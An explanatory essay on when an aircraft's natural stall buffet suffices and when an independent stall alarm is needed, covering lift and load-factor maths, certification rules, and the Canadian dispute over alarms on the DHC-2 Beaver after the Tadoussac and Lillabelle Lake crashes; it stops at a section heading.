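# When a natural cue is enough warning of failure and when an independent alarm is required

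## How an aircraft warns of a stall, by itself and by a device

Many systems show signs of trouble before they fail. An engine runs rough before it quits, a wing shakes before it stops lifting, and an automated system's answers may get worse before they become useless. A natural cue is a sign like these, produced by the system's own behaviour without added equipment. An independent alarm is a device that senses approaching failure and signals it, so the operator does not have to notice the natural cue. Designers and regulators have to decide when the natural cue is enough and when to require an alarm.

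Some aircraft have an alarm for an aerodynamic stall, while in others pilots rely on feeling the aircraft shake. Canada's accident investigator and its aviation regulator have disagreed since 2017 over the de Havilland DHC-2 Beaver, a 1940s bush plane without a stall alarm.

### Lift, angle of attack and the stall

A wing makes lift by moving through air. The amount of lift depends on the speed and density of the air, the size of the wing, and the angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and the chord, a straight line from the wing's front edge to its back edge. It is not the same as the angle between the nose and the horizon. An aircraft that is sinking with its nose level can have a large angle of attack because the air meets it from below.

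The standard equation for lift (L) is L = C_L × ½ρV² × S, where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C_L the coefficient of lift, which grows with the angle of attack. A slower aircraft therefore needs a larger angle to stay up. *Aerodynamics of Flight*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), illustrates level flight with angles of 3° at high speed, 6° at cruising speed and 12° at low speed.

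C_L rises with angle of attack only up to a critical angle. On the wing section that the FAA plots, it peaks at 20° and then drops quickly. Beyond the critical angle, the air separates from the curved upper surface and breaks into eddies, so lift falls and drag rises. This is a stall, and it can happen while the engine is running normally. If one wing stalls more deeply than the other, it drops and produces more drag, and the aircraft begins to rotate. Pilots call this an incipient spin. An aircraft usually loses height while recovering from a stall, and much more while recovering from a spin.

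For a given setting of the flaps (the hinged panels that reshape the wing for take-off and landing), the critical angle of attack stays the same whatever the weight, bank or air temperature. Pilots talk about "stall speed" because most have an airspeed indicator and many have no gauge for angle of attack. The published stall speed holds only for steady, straight flight at one weight. In an example from the FAA, a pilot diving at 100 knots pulls back sharply on the controls. The nose comes up at once, but the aircraft keeps travelling downwards for a moment, so the angle of attack jumps and the wing stalls far above the published speed.

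### Why stall speed rises in a turn

Turning has a similar effect, only more gradually. To turn, the pilot banks the aircraft, which tilts the lift force to one side. Part of the lift now pulls the aircraft round the corner and only the upright part, L cos φ for a bank angle φ, holds up the weight W. To stay level the pilot needs L cos φ = W, so the wing must make lift equal to W / cos φ. The ratio of lift to weight is the load factor, n:

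n = 1 / cos φ

The pilot gets the extra lift by pulling back, which increases the angle of attack. At the critical angle, C_L is at its maximum, so any further lift must come from more speed. Lift is proportional to the square of speed, so the stall speed in the turn is the straight-flight stall speed multiplied by √n.

The last column below applies this to a stall speed of 60 mph, the flight manual's figure for a Beaver with its flaps up, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A15Q0120*.

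| Bank angle | Load factor n | Multiplier √n | Stall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60 mph |
| 30° | 1.15 | 1.07 | 64 mph |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1.19 | 71 mph |
| 60° | 2.00 | 1.41 | 85 mph |

The first 30 degrees of bank raise the stall speed by between four and five mph, and the next 30 raise it by about twenty. At 75 mph, this aircraft is 15 mph above its stall speed with its wings level but barely above it at 50 degrees of bank, though the airspeed indicator shows the same speed. The formula applies only if the pilot holds height. Letting the aircraft sink in the turn lowers the load, but this is of limited use near the ground.

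### How separated air shakes the aircraft

As the angle of attack climbs towards the critical value, the airflow separates from part of the wing first, and turbulent air streams off the back edge. If the tail lies in its path, the turbulence strikes the tail and shakes the airframe, an effect called buffet. The turbulence also rocks the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that the control column moves, so the pilot can feel the column pulse. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* lists buffet among the signs of an impending stall, when the wing is close to its critical angle but has not yet passed it.

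AOPA's *Natural Stall Warning*, an explainer from an American pilots' association, points out two merits of buffet. It usually grows as the stall gets closer, so the pilot can judge from its strength how much margin remains, and it cannot fail because of a broken wire or a bent sensor. But it depends on the shape of the aircraft. On a low-wing aircraft with a T-tail, where the horizontal surface sits on top of the fin, the turbulent air may pass underneath the tail and the pilot may feel nothing.

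Other natural cues include an unusually high nose and a change in the sound of the air. A wing may also dip for no obvious reason, or the nose may wander from side to side. Less air flows over the control surfaces, so the aircraft responds later and the pilot has to move the controls further for the same effect. Pilots call such controls "sloppy" or "mushy". The Transportation Safety Board lists light control forces as a mark of slow flight, whereas AOPA tells pilots to watch for an unusually heavy pull on the column. Both can be right, because slow air presses weakly on the control surfaces, but a pilot who slows down without readjusting the trim (the setting that holds the column in place for a chosen speed) has to keep pulling harder to hold the nose up.

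Most of these cues indicate low speed and only indirectly a stall. In a steep turn or a hard pull-up, the wing can reach its critical angle of attack while air still flows fast over the controls, so they may not go slack. A high nose is also unreliable, because an aircraft can stall in any attitude. Buffet is most closely tied to the stall, because airflow separating from the wing causes both.

### How a stall warning device works

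A stall warning system measures something at the wing or fuselage that changes with the angle of attack, and sets off a signal when the measurement passes a chosen value. On small aircraft, the measurement relies on the movement of the stagnation point, the point near the front edge of the wing where the oncoming air divides to flow above and below. As the angle of attack increases, this point moves down and back under the edge. It moves furthest near the stall, where a sensor needs to be accurate.

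Leonard Greene's lift detector uses a small tab on the wing's leading edge. It dates from the 1940s, and modernised versions are still in use. According to AVweb's *Stall Warning Systems*, by a former flight-test engineer, air flowing under the wing holds the tab back in cruise. When the stagnation point moves behind the tab, the flow pushes the tab forward, closing a small switch that turns on the warning.

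Many Cessnas have a stall warning that works without electricity. At a high angle of attack, low pressure at a hole in the wing draws air across a plastic reed, which makes a noise in the cockpit. The Cirrus SR22 also has a hole, but Cirrus' *Stall Warning System* describes an electrical system in which a pressure switch behind the hole sounds a horn, lights a red message and disconnects the autopilot. Marsh writes in *How It Works* that such horns start five to ten knots before the stall. According to the magazine *Flying*, vanes, another type of sensor, are sturdier than reeds and easier to heat against ice but need power, while reeds are cheap and light but can clog.

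Larger aircraft usually have a vane on the side of the fuselage that swings to line up with the airflow. A computer compares the vane's angle with the stalling angle that test pilots have recorded for each flap setting, and may also adjust for ice. The warning traditionally comes from a stick shaker, a motor that shakes the control column. The shaker imitates buffet, the natural cue, and adds a lot of noise. Some aircraft also have a stick pusher, which moves the column forward to prevent the stall.

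Under the Transportation Safety Board's definition, each of these is an independent alarm because it does not depend on the pilot recognising buffet or the aircraft's other natural behaviour near the stall. But a simple horn loses some of the information in those natural cues. It stays at one volume right through the stall, so the pilot can tell that the aircraft has crossed a threshold but not how fast the remaining margin is shrinking.

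### What any warning has to do

A warning, whether a horn or a shudder, has to appear far enough before the failure for the operator to act. It also has to be distinguishable from other events and appear in every condition in which the failure can occur.

A warning must come before the stall, but some of the clearest signs of a stall appear only once the wing has stalled. When the nose drops and the pilot cannot stop it, perhaps with an uncommanded roll, the wing has already passed its critical angle of attack.

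The margin between the warning and the stall must give the pilot time to notice the warning, understand it and lower the nose. FAA guidance on stall training ranks reducing the angle of attack as the most important action in recovering from either an impending or a full stall. Certification rules often express the margin in speed, with five knots a common minimum, but the time this gives the pilot depends on how quickly the aircraft is slowing. An aircraft losing one knot per second takes five seconds to lose five knots, while one losing three knots per second, as it may in a mishandled turn, takes less than two. The UK CAA's *CS 22.207 Stall warning*, a rule for gliders, allows the margin to be measured in speed or time and sets an upper limit on both, because a warning can also come too early to be useful. The warning must start between 1.05 and 1.1 times the stall speed, or between two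 and five seconds before the stall.

The Transportation Safety Board asks for an indication clear enough that a pilot cannot mistake the stall for another type of event. A pilot could mistake buffet for ordinary rough air, which also shakes an aircraft. Under the stricter guidance to EASA's *CS 25.201 Stall demonstration*, part of the European rules for large aeroplanes, the warning must capture the pilot's attention whatever else the pilot is doing. A horn can also fail to do this. AOPA mentions cabin speakers too quiet to hear through a headset with the engine at high power.

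The hardest requirement to check is that the warning works in every condition, because a warning that works on a calm test flight may depend on something that later changes. AVweb describes the crash of an Embraer Phenom 100, a small business jet, at Gaithersburg, Maryland, in December 2014. Ice makes a wing stall at a smaller angle and a higher speed, so the Phenom's warning system changed to a separate setting when the pilot switched on the de-icing equipment. The pilot did not switch it on, and as ice built up, the wing stalled before the horn sounded or the stick pusher acted.

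### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

The Phenom's silent horn was a miss, which is a failure to warn when danger is present. A T-tail that never shakes also produces a miss. A false alarm is a warning when danger is absent. A miss differs from a warning that goes unnoticed, because more training may help a pilot notice faint buffet but can't help with buffet that doesn't occur.

If an engineer sets a stall horn with a fixed sensor to sound at a smaller angle of attack, it will catch more of the stalls that develop quickly, but it will also sound in more turns and landings that would have ended safely. The best setting depends on how much harm a missed stall and an unneeded warning would each do. In the dual systems that AVweb describes, either computer can set off the warning on its own, since an unneeded warning does little harm, but both are needed to activate the stick pusher, because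 a push at the wrong moment is dangerous.

How often an alarm is right also depends on the base rate, which is how common the danger is. In an invented example, one turn in a thousand comes close to a stall, and an alarm catches 99 of every 100 such turns but also sounds in one of every 100 safe ones. Over 100,000 turns, the alarm catches 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and sounds in 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. The pilot hears 1,098 alarms, and about 9% of them are real. The share is this low because dangerous turns are rare, even though the device is accurate. A pilot who hears mostly false alarms may start to ignore them, which is the problem AOPA describes with a horn that sounds too early.

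### Three positions

Transport Canada, the regulator, holds that the Beaver's natural behaviour gives pilots time to recognise an approaching stall and avoid it. On that view, an aircraft with a clear natural cue can fly without an alarm. The Transportation Safety Board, the investigator, considers the Beaver's buffet an inadequate warning and says every commercially operated Beaver in Canada should have a stall warning system. Supporters of angle-of-attack displays and stick pushers would rather not depend on a last-moment warning. The displays continuously show pilots their remaining margin before a stall, and the pushers act to prevent one.

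## The case that a clear natural cue is enough

Regulators approve aircraft by type. Once the manufacturer shows, mostly through flight tests, that a design meets published rules, the regulator issues a type certificate. The certificate comes with limits on weight, balance, speed and manoeuvres, which together form the certified envelope. Later rules do not normally apply to a design that is already certified, so the Beavers flying today need only meet the stall rules of the 1940s.

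Since at least 1945, such rules have required a clear warning before a stall, but not a device to give it. Transport Canada's position on the Beaver follows from this. If test pilots find that the buffet is early and clear enough, the aircraft already has its stall warning, and owners may add a horn as an improvement.

### From "juddering" to "clear and distinctive"

De Havilland designed the Beaver to the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements of 1945, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada quotes two of them. As an aircraft approached a stall from straight flight, there "shall" be no violent wing drop and no tendency to spin. The aircraft "should" also give clear warning, "by juddering or other means", in both straight and turning flight. Neither passage specifies a speed or time margin, or a bank angle for the turn.

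American rules of the period were more exact. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, a predecessor of the FAA, published them in the 1950s in a manual that included the agency's interpretations. Section 3.120 of the Civil Air Regulations required a "clear and distinctive" stall warning in straight and turning flight, with the flaps and landing gear in any position. The warning had to start between 5 and 10 mph above the stalling speed and continue until the stall.

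The agency admitted that it could not describe every acceptable warning precisely, so it offered a list as a guide. The first item was buffeting, which included a "nibble" in the elevator, ailerons or rudder and the sound of metal panels flexing. The agency also accepted a heavy pull on the stick, the stick's position or the distance the pilot had to move it, and an instrument such as a horn, light or dial. It rejected the aircraft's attitude as a warning, along with an inability to hold a heading or keep the wings level. It gave no reasons, but attitude is an unreliable cue and the other two may appear only after the stall.

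These rules still matter because most small single-engine and light twin-engine aircraft now flying were certified under them, according to the magazine Piper Flyer. The magazine was answering a reader who had thought every aircraft needed a stall warning system but had heard of a Piper Comanche without one.

The FAA's later rule for small aeroplanes, last amended in 1996 and reproduced in RisingUp's *Sec. 23.207 — Stall warning*, still let a manufacturer provide the warning through the aircraft's "inherent aerodynamic qualities" or through a device. The minimum margin was 5 knots. A light or dial that the crew had to look at inside the cockpit was no longer enough by itself. The rule replaced the old upper limit of 10 mph with a requirement that the warning not go off during a take-off or landing approach flown by the published procedures. For accelerated turning stalls, in which the pilot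 tightens the turn and loses speed faster, the rule gave no figure but required the warning to come early enough for the pilot to avert the stall.

Fixed margins had caused difficulty before. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which wrote the American rules at the time, had required a margin of a set percentage above the stalling speed in another part of its regulations. It later called that requirement "completely inflexible" and agreed to accept other margins if a pilot could expect sufficient warning.

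The current American rule for small aeroplanes requires a "clear and distinctive stall warning" with enough margin to prevent an accidental stall, but does not specify the size of the margin or the means of warning, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 23.2150*, a copy last checked in February 2026. Transport Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations (CARs)* have used the same wording since September 2021 for new designs with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 8,618 kg. A nearby section on vibration expressly allows "stall warning buffet". Manufacturers show compliance by a method the regulator accepts, which may be an industry standard. iTeh Standards' *Standard Specification for Low-Speed Flight Characteristics of Aircraft* lists one that covers stall warning and spinning.

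The rule for large aeroplanes is the most detailed. Under CustomsMobile's *§ 25.207*, the stall warning may also come from either the aircraft's inherent aerodynamic qualities or a device, though a visual device alone is again not acceptable. When the aircraft slows by no more than one knot per second, the warning must start at least 5 knots or 5% above the stall speed, whichever is greater.

In another test, the pilot flies a turn with a load factor of at least 1.5, which corresponds to a level turn at about 48 degrees of bank, while the speed falls by at least two knots per second. After the warning starts, the pilot waits at least one second before acting and must still be able to prevent the stall. In icing conditions, the rule normally requires the warning to come by the same means as in clear air. Europe's counterpart, CS 25.207, also allows either a natural or an artificial warning.

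### Whether new aircraft must have an alarm

The certification rules do not support the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's 2017 statement that "a stall warning system is now required for the certification of new aircraft". The Board repeated the claim in March 2022 in *TSB Recommendation A17-01*.

| Aircraft | Stall warning rule | Can buffet be the warning? | Margin before the stall |
|---|---|---|---|
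| DHC-2 Beaver | British requirements of 1945 | Yes | No figure in the passage quoted |
| Older American light aircraft | Civil Air Regulations, 3.120 | Yes | 5 to 10 mph |
| Small aeroplanes under the later FAA rule | Former § 23.207 | Yes | At least 5 knots |
| New small aeroplanes in the US and Canada | § 23.2150 and 523.2150 | Yes, as the rules name no means | Enough to prevent an accidental stall |
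| Large aeroplanes in the US | § 25.207 | Yes | At least 5 knots or 5% |

Canada's earlier rule for small aeroplanes, 523.207, was no stricter. Transport Canada's guidance on it allowed for manufacturers who could show compliance through the aircraft's inherent aerodynamic qualities.

The mistake may have come from the wording, since the rules require a stall warning, while the Board uses "stall warning system" to mean a device. The claim is closer to the truth as a description of what manufacturers install. CTV News' *B.C. plane crash renews safety board call to Transport Canada* reported in July 2024 that, according to the Board, a few aircraft types still in commercial use, including the Beaver, lack such a system.

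Transport Canada's guidance for large aeroplanes, *Stall, Compliance* (2023), states that "an artificial stall warning system may be required" for designs that show no natural sign a crew could recognise with the required margin. On this approach, the manufacturer tests the aeroplane in flight first and adds an alarm if the tests show that the natural warning is inadequate.

The same guidance sets demanding conditions for an alarm once a manufacturer has chosen one. Evaluators should consider whether a pilot could hear it through noise-reducing earphones, with radio traffic at normal volume and other warnings sounding. A stick shaker that the pilot can only feel may not be distinct enough, because under modern automatic flight control the pilot may not be holding the column. Pilots also mostly feel buffet, but Transport Canada's concern doesn't seem to apply to a Beaver pilot in a low turn,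 who is flying by hand.

### How a flight test shows that a cue is clear

Under the American rules of the 1950s, the pilot of a light aircraft first trimmed it to fly straight at about 1.5 times its stalling speed. The pilot then raised the nose until the aircraft was just above stalling speed, and pulled back gently enough that it lost no more than one mile per hour each second. The stall came when the nose dropped and the pilot could not stop it, or when the control reached the end of its travel. The margin was the difference between the speed at which the warning began and the speed at the stall.

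Pilots flew the test with the engine idling and again at high power (90% of maximum continuous power for aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds). The aircraft had to pass with the flaps and landing gear in any position and with its load where it made recovery hardest. In a separate test of recovery, the pilot tightened a turn at 30 degrees of bank until the aircraft stalled. The aircraft then had to return to level flight without losing too much height, rolling out of control or tending towards an uncontrollable spin. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.201, Stall Demonstration* (2022) also specifies 30-degree banked turns for large aeroplanes, with power off and on.

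An airspeed indicator can measure the margin, but a test pilot has to judge whether the buffet is distinctive enough for another pilot to recognise. The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) includes such decisions in its subject, which it describes as "flight tests and pilot judgements". The test pilot is rested, alert and expecting a stall, so a pass shows that the cue appears in the tested conditions and that a pilot who is paying attention can identify it. Defenders of the natural cue consider this a fair standard, because certification also assumes that a trained pilot will respond correctly to a horn.

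### How the Beaver passed

Canada published the Beaver's type certificate on 12 March 1948. The Transportation Safety Board accepts that flight tests for the certificate showed the buffet was a clear warning by the standards of the time, and that the aircraft therefore needed no alarm. The flight manual describes the stall as "gentle at all normal conditions of load and flap", with "a slight vibration" by which pilots may anticipate it. According to the manual, the aircraft tends to roll if the pilot lets the nose swing sideways during the stall, and the pilot must correct this immediately.

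"Slight" and "clear" are compatible standards if a clear cue is one that a pilot can recognise, however weak it is. The American list of acceptable warnings supports this reading, since it includes an elevator "nibble". But a slight vibration is easier to miss than a strong one when the pilot is distracted or rough air is already shaking the aircraft.

Later tests broadly agreed with the manual. Transport Canada's engineers flew the Beaver and called its stall gentle and its recovery conventional. Aeronautical Testing Service, a company designing small fins to control airflow over the wing, tested an unmodified Beaver in loading conditions that the 1945 rules had not specifically required. It found the stall acceptable when the load was towards the front. Neither result, as the Board reports it, covers a stall in a steep turn under power.

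De Havilland had a stall alarm for the Beaver when the aircraft was certified. According to Transport Canada's *Installation in DHC-2 Aeroplanes Not Originally Equipped of an Artificial Stall Warning* (2014), it was optional on the standard model but compulsory on aircraft with crop-spraying equipment, and some US Army aircraft also had it. Every Turbo Beaver, a later version, left the factory with provision for a similar system. Transport Canada does not explain the rule for crop sprayers, but these aircraft routinely turn close to the ground. The natural cue was enough to certify the standard Beaver, though apparently not enough for all the aircraft's uses.

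### Why rely on the natural cue

Buffet has no parts of its own to break, but a warning device does, so someone has to plan for its failure. Under Transport Canada's guidance for large aeroplanes, the chance of the stall warning and the stick pusher both failing should be about one in ten million per flight hour or lower. Small aircraft rely on simpler precautions. Viking Air, which currently holds the Beaver's type certificate, developed an alarm for the aircraft with a test feature that helps only if the pilot uses it.

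In 2009 a Beaver stalled on take-off and six of the eight people on board died. The aircraft's stall alarm was not working, which the Board identified as a cause or contributing factor. The crash is good evidence that owners cannot assume an installed alarm works. It gives little support for relying on buffet instead, because buffet did not prevent the crash either.

A pilot cannot switch off buffet, the natural shaking that warns of a stall. The former FAA rule let manufacturers of aerobatic aircraft fit a mute button for an artificial warning, because pilots often stall these aircraft on purpose. The artificial warning had to arm automatically for take-off and again for the approach, a precaution that buffet does not need.

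Buffet and the stall share a cause, so a change in the wing can affect both. If the air begins to separate at a smaller angle than the designers expected, the shaking can begin earlier too, as long as the separated air still hits the tail hard enough for the pilot to feel it. A device's preset threshold does not adjust to such a change, as the Phenom's icing accident showed.

Pilots can also learn to recognise the cue. At Air Saguenay, a Quebec floatplane operator, pilots practised stalls each spring by slowing a Beaver gradually in straight flight or a shallow turn. The Board found that the signs appeared clearly and progressively in these exercises and left the pilot "ample time to avoid the stall". Pilots had to make a deliberate effort to reach a stall. The Board also thought that such practice might make pilots too confident about steep turns, which the exercises left out.

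### The certified envelope

Transport Canada's main argument is that the Beaver's natural cue works within the aircraft's certified envelope. In its 2014 safety alert, the regulator told owners that the accident record indicated no "particular stall-related problem" with the aircraft inside that envelope. It used the same words in its *2017 air recommendations*, which responded to the Board's call for compulsory alarms.

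Transport Canada made an earlier version of this argument in 2009. After a 2007 crash in Alaska, the FAA had questioned the Beaver's stall characteristics and recommended alarms. Transport Canada replied that the crashed aircraft was missing a fin that its approved modification required. It saw no point in commenting on the behaviour of an aircraft in an unapproved configuration, but it called the advice about alarms judicious.

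In its 2014 alert, Transport Canada recommended an alarm for every Beaver because it "can enhance operational safety". The regulator considers the alarm extra safety that it would like owners to buy, beyond what the law should require, which the Beaver met in 1948. This is why it could agree "in principle" with the Board and still decide in 2019 not to make the alarm compulsory.

The statement about the accident record is hard to check because neither the alert nor the 2017 reply gives a rate. In March 2019 Transport Canada told the Board that it had found 120 Beaver accidents between 2001 and 2016, 13 of which (about 11%) included a stall. This figure doesn't show whether the Beaver stalls more often than similar aircraft, because it comes without hours flown or a comparison with other types. It also doesn't separate flights inside the envelope from flights outside it.

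The main objection to this position is that certification tests are gentler than the conditions that lead to accidents. Test pilots slow down gradually at a safe height, whereas the Board is concerned with steep turns under power near the ground, in which the Beaver and many other aircraft can enter a spin with few or no warning signs.

Transport Canada's defenders can reply that a certificate applies only to the conditions it covers. If an operator overloads a Beaver or loads it too far back, nobody has shown that the aircraft will give warning or stall as the manual describes. The remedy is to load it properly, and no one would rewrite the rules for a wing because somebody flew it above its maximum weight. This argument is convincing for weight and balance, and Transport Canada's expert panel relied on it in 2019 to explain some of the stall accidents it reviewed.

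The case is less convincing for steep turns, because the rules can permit steeper turns than the stall tests cover. Under the Civil Aeronautics Administration's interpretation, normal flying included turns at up to 60 degrees of bank, but the turning stall test required only 30. Most of the rise in stall speed up to 60 degrees comes after 30. An aircraft could therefore be within its permitted limits but well outside the conditions of its stall tests. The Beaver was built to the British requirements, so these American figures do not establish which turns de Havilland tested. The Beaver that crashed near Tadoussac in 2015 was within its weight and balance limits, by the Board's estimate, and banked at about 50 degrees.

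Newer rules have narrowed this gap by requiring acceptable behaviour in accelerated turning stalls and, for large aeroplanes, by requiring the test at a load factor of 1.5. They do not require the Beaver to be retested. An operator can also narrow the gap by flying more gently. After the accident, Air Saguenay banned turns steeper than 30 degrees with passengers on board and set a minimum height of 500 feet above the ground. It also flew stalls in steep turns at a safe height and added a description of the signs to its spring training.

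With limits like these, the argument from the envelope is much stronger, because the aircraft stays closer to the conditions in which its buffet is known to work. The argument still depends on the buffet occurring, and Transport Canada's 2019 study found that in specific configurations the Beaver "provides little natural warning of an impending stall". By the reasoning in Transport Canada's guidance for large aeroplanes, a manufacturer may need to install an alarm in that situation.

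## The case that an independent alarm is required

The Transportation Safety Board had doubted for years that the Beaver's buffet was enough warning of a stall, but it asked for compulsory alarms only after a crash near Tadoussac, Quebec, on 23 August 2015. An experienced Beaver instructor had stalled the aircraft in clear, calm weather, and investigators found nothing wrong with it.

### The Tadoussac accident

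Air Saguenay flew tourists from Lac Long in a Beaver on floats. The flights took about 20 minutes and looped over a marine park known for its whales, then inland over forested hills. The pilot had already made three that morning when he took off at 11:04 with five passengers. He crossed the park at the prescribed 2,000 feet above sea level, then descended to about 1,100 feet over hills that rose to about 1,000.

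He was the company's assistant chief pilot. He had 5,989 flying hours, 4,230 of them in Beavers, and had taught on the type for about ten years. He had also taken part in test flights that assessed how the Beaver stalls in different conditions. In his most recent proficiency check, he had shown the chief pilot slow flight, stall recovery and turns at 30 and 45 degrees of bank.

At 11:26:49 the pilot began a steep left turn about 110 feet above a hilltop, probably to look at a family of bears. Investigators reconstructed the turn from his GPS, which stored a position every five seconds. The speed rose from 73 to 85 mph as the bank steepened, then fell to 60 mph at a bank of about 50 degrees. The aircraft climbed about 40 feet while the ground dropped away beneath it, so it was about 175 feet above the crash site when it stalled. It fell nose first and hit rock 18 seconds after the turn began,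 killing all six people on board.

The wreckage showed no sign that the aircraft was still rotating on impact. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded from this that the pilot had stopped the incipient spin with right rudder. This means he reacted correctly to the spin but was too low to pull out of the dive.

The Board named four causes and contributing factors, three of which did not involve alarms. The pilot habitually manoeuvred close to the ground, although the rules for such flights set a minimum of 300 feet. The company had set no limits of its own on height or manoeuvres, and its managers did not know how he flew. The aircraft then stalled in the turn, too low to recover. The fourth was that the aircraft had no stall alarm or angle-of-attack display, which the Board called "the last line of defence".

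### The stall speed in the turn

At 50 degrees of bank, n = 1 / cos 50° = 1.56 and √n = 1.25, so the Beaver's flaps-up stall speed rises from 60 mph to about 75 mph in a level turn. The pilot's speed fell from 85 mph to 60 mph, about 15 mph below the stall speed in that turn.

But investigators could not establish the position of the flaps, because fire had damaged the controls. With the flaps set for landing, the flight manual gives a stall speed of 45 mph, which rises to 56 mph in a 50-degree bank. The manual's speeds are for the maximum weight of 5,090 pounds, and this aircraft weighed about 4,705. Stall speed varies with the square root of weight, so the stall speeds at that bank angle fall by about 4%, to 72 mph with flaps up and 54 mph with landing flap. A stall at 60 mph is between the two, which would fit flaps that were partly down, though engine power also lowers the stall speed,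 and the GPS figures are estimates.

Flap position also matters when interpreting the pilot's earlier flights. Six days before the accident he flew low 12 times, eight of them over the place where he later crashed, and turned at 56 to 74 mph with up to 45 degrees of bank. In several low turns he was below the flaps-up stall speed, so he presumably had some flap down. The Board inferred that his personal limit had moved close to the aircraft's limit. A horn might have sounded in some of those turns and discouraged him from flying that way, or he might have grown used to hearing it.

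### Why the Board wants an alarm

According to the Board, the natural signs of a stall are clear in Air Saguenay's practice stalls but "much more subtle" in a steep turn under power. The Board therefore thought the Tadoussac aircraft probably gave very few signs. It inferred this from how Beavers and other aircraft behave, since nobody survived and the aircraft carried no flight recorder. Transport Canada's 2019 study later gave the inference some support.

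The pilot taught stalls in this aircraft and knew that it stalls more abruptly in a steep turn. If buffet were enough warning for any trained pilot, it should have been enough for him. The Board concluded that he did not detect the stall in time. It also could not rule out that years of teaching gentle stalls had made him too confident.

His attention may have been on the bears, and his view of the ground could also have misled him. In a turn at normal height, the lower wingtip seems to move backwards over the ground, but below a certain height (328 feet for this turn) it seems to move forwards. A pilot looking at the ground may respond by pressing the inside rudder pedal, which can make the lower wing stall first if the aircraft is close to the stall. The Board thought this illusion might have contributed. More practice with buffet would not necessarily help a pilot who is looking outside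 and misjudging what he sees, whereas a horn does not require him to look anywhere.

A pilot at 175 feet is also too low to treat the stall itself as the warning and then recover, as students do at a safe height. An object dropped from 175 feet reaches the ground in about 3.3 seconds, and an aircraft pointing straight down needs far more than 175 feet to level out. This is why the Board insists that the warning be immediate as well as unmistakable.

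According to the Board, buffet in a steep turn fails both tests, so a warning device is required. The Board's definition of a stall warning system excludes anything that depends on the pilot recognising buffet, so better training in how buffet feels may be useful but cannot replace the device.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that an alarm would come early enough. Transport Canada replied in 2019 that, in the configurations where the Beaver gives little natural warning, a pilot with an alarm would still have little or no time to react. The Board rejected this in its file on Recommendation A17-01, but neither side published a figure in seconds for how long the pilot would have.

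The Tadoussac data allow a rough estimate of how much warning a stall horn would have given. The fall took about three of the 18 seconds, so the speed dropped from 85 to 60 mph in at most 15 seconds, an average of at least 1.7 mph per second. At that rate, a horn set to sound five knots before the stall would have given about three and a half seconds of warning, and one set at ten knots about seven. The real warning would probably have been shorter, because the steepening bank was raising the stall speed while the airspeed fell. Three seconds is enough for a pilot who eases the control column forward by reflex, but not much for one who first has to work out what the noise means. The estimate gives some support to both sides, though Transport Canada's "little to no time" looks too strong for this turn.

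### The warnings before 2017

The FAA's advice about alarms after the 2007 Alaska crash reached Canada in August 2008, as one of five recommendations on the Beaver. Transport Canada, which could have started changing the regulations itself, replied in 2009 that owners of existing Beavers were unlikely to install alarms without such a change.

The next call for action came from a panel that the British Columbia Coroners Service set up to review four floatplane accidents. In March 2012 the panel asked Transport Canada to formally review stall warning systems, including angle-of-attack indicators, for all certified aircraft.

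Later that year a Cochrane Air Service Beaver crashed at Lillabelle Lake, Ontario. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A12O0071* describes strengthening wind that day, with gusts up to 34 knots in the area around the time of the accident. The pilot, who had about 300 hours in Beavers, tried to land into the wind across a narrow part of the lake, with about 1,800 feet of water available. Gusts kept the aircraft from settling, and about halfway across he gave up the landing and applied full power. The nose rose and swung left, the aircraft rolled left, and it hit the water partly upside down. The front passenger escaped, but the pilot and the other passenger drowned.

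The Board thought the aircraft had probably stalled. It was within its weight and balance limits, and the pilot had practised stalls and rejected landings that May. The wind was turbulent over the trees and rising ground beside the lake, and would have shaken the aircraft whether or not it was close to a stall. The Board warned that a pilot could mistake buffet for turbulence and miss the Beaver's only warning of a stall.

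At Tadoussac the air was calm and the cue was probably faint. At Lillabelle Lake there may have been plenty of buffet, but the pilot may have been unable to tell it from the gusts. An alarm that senses angle of attack could help with either problem, although gusts also change the angle of attack and could briefly set off the horn when no stall is coming.

The 2013 report on Lillabelle Lake listed the missing alarm as a risk, not as a cause of the crash. In it, the Board raised a formal "safety concern" that buffet alone might be insufficient warning. The Board did not recommend alarms, though it did recommend shoulder harnesses for seaplane passengers and underwater escape training for crews. The report also correctly quoted the certification rule that the Board misstated in 2017.

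In June 2014 Viking Air advised owners to install or upgrade an alarm, and Transport Canada's *Civil Aviation Safety Alert* (2014) gave the same advice in July. The alert repeated, almost word for word, the Board's statement that alarms can give "a clear and compelling warning" of a stall. Viking's improved system, which remained voluntary, uses the original lift detector on the front edge of the wing, with a horn and a warning light in a more visible place on the instrument panel.

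### Recommendation A17-01

By 2017 Canada had 382 registered Beavers, 223 of them in commercial use. In its assessment the following year, the Board could find only four with a stall warning system. All four were in the commercial fleet, where they made up less than 2% of the Beavers. Transport Canada's 2009 prediction had proved accurate. Three years is a short time for a small operator to modify an old aircraft, but four installations did not suggest that many owners were in the process of doing so.

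In its Tadoussac report, released that September, the Board recommended that the Department of Transport require a stall warning system on every commercially operated Beaver in Canada. It argued that more low-altitude stalls were likely because bush pilots have to fly low as part of their work, and that such stalls are usually catastrophic. The recommendation covers commercial aircraft "at a minimum", because their passengers rely on the operator to choose the equipment, but it does not cover about 160 private Beavers.

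The Board's list of Air Saguenay's own safety measures after the accident does not include an alarm.

In December 2017 Transport Canada promised a study. The Board first rated this response as showing "Satisfactory Intent", then said in 2019 that it could not assess the response. Transport Canada decided in December 2019 not to require an alarm, after an expert panel judged that one might have helped in only a minority of the stall accidents it examined. The Board changed its rating to "Unsatisfactory" in March 2020 and kept that rating in March 2022.

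The file was still dormant in January 2026. The Board calls a file dormant when a risk remains but the regulator plans no further action and more assessments are unlikely to change anything. Its chair, Yoan Marier, said in NWONewsWatch's *Safety advocate, regulator at odds over iconic bush plane* that Transport Canada had in effect told the Board it would do nothing, so he thought progress was unlikely.

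### The crashes that renewed the dispute

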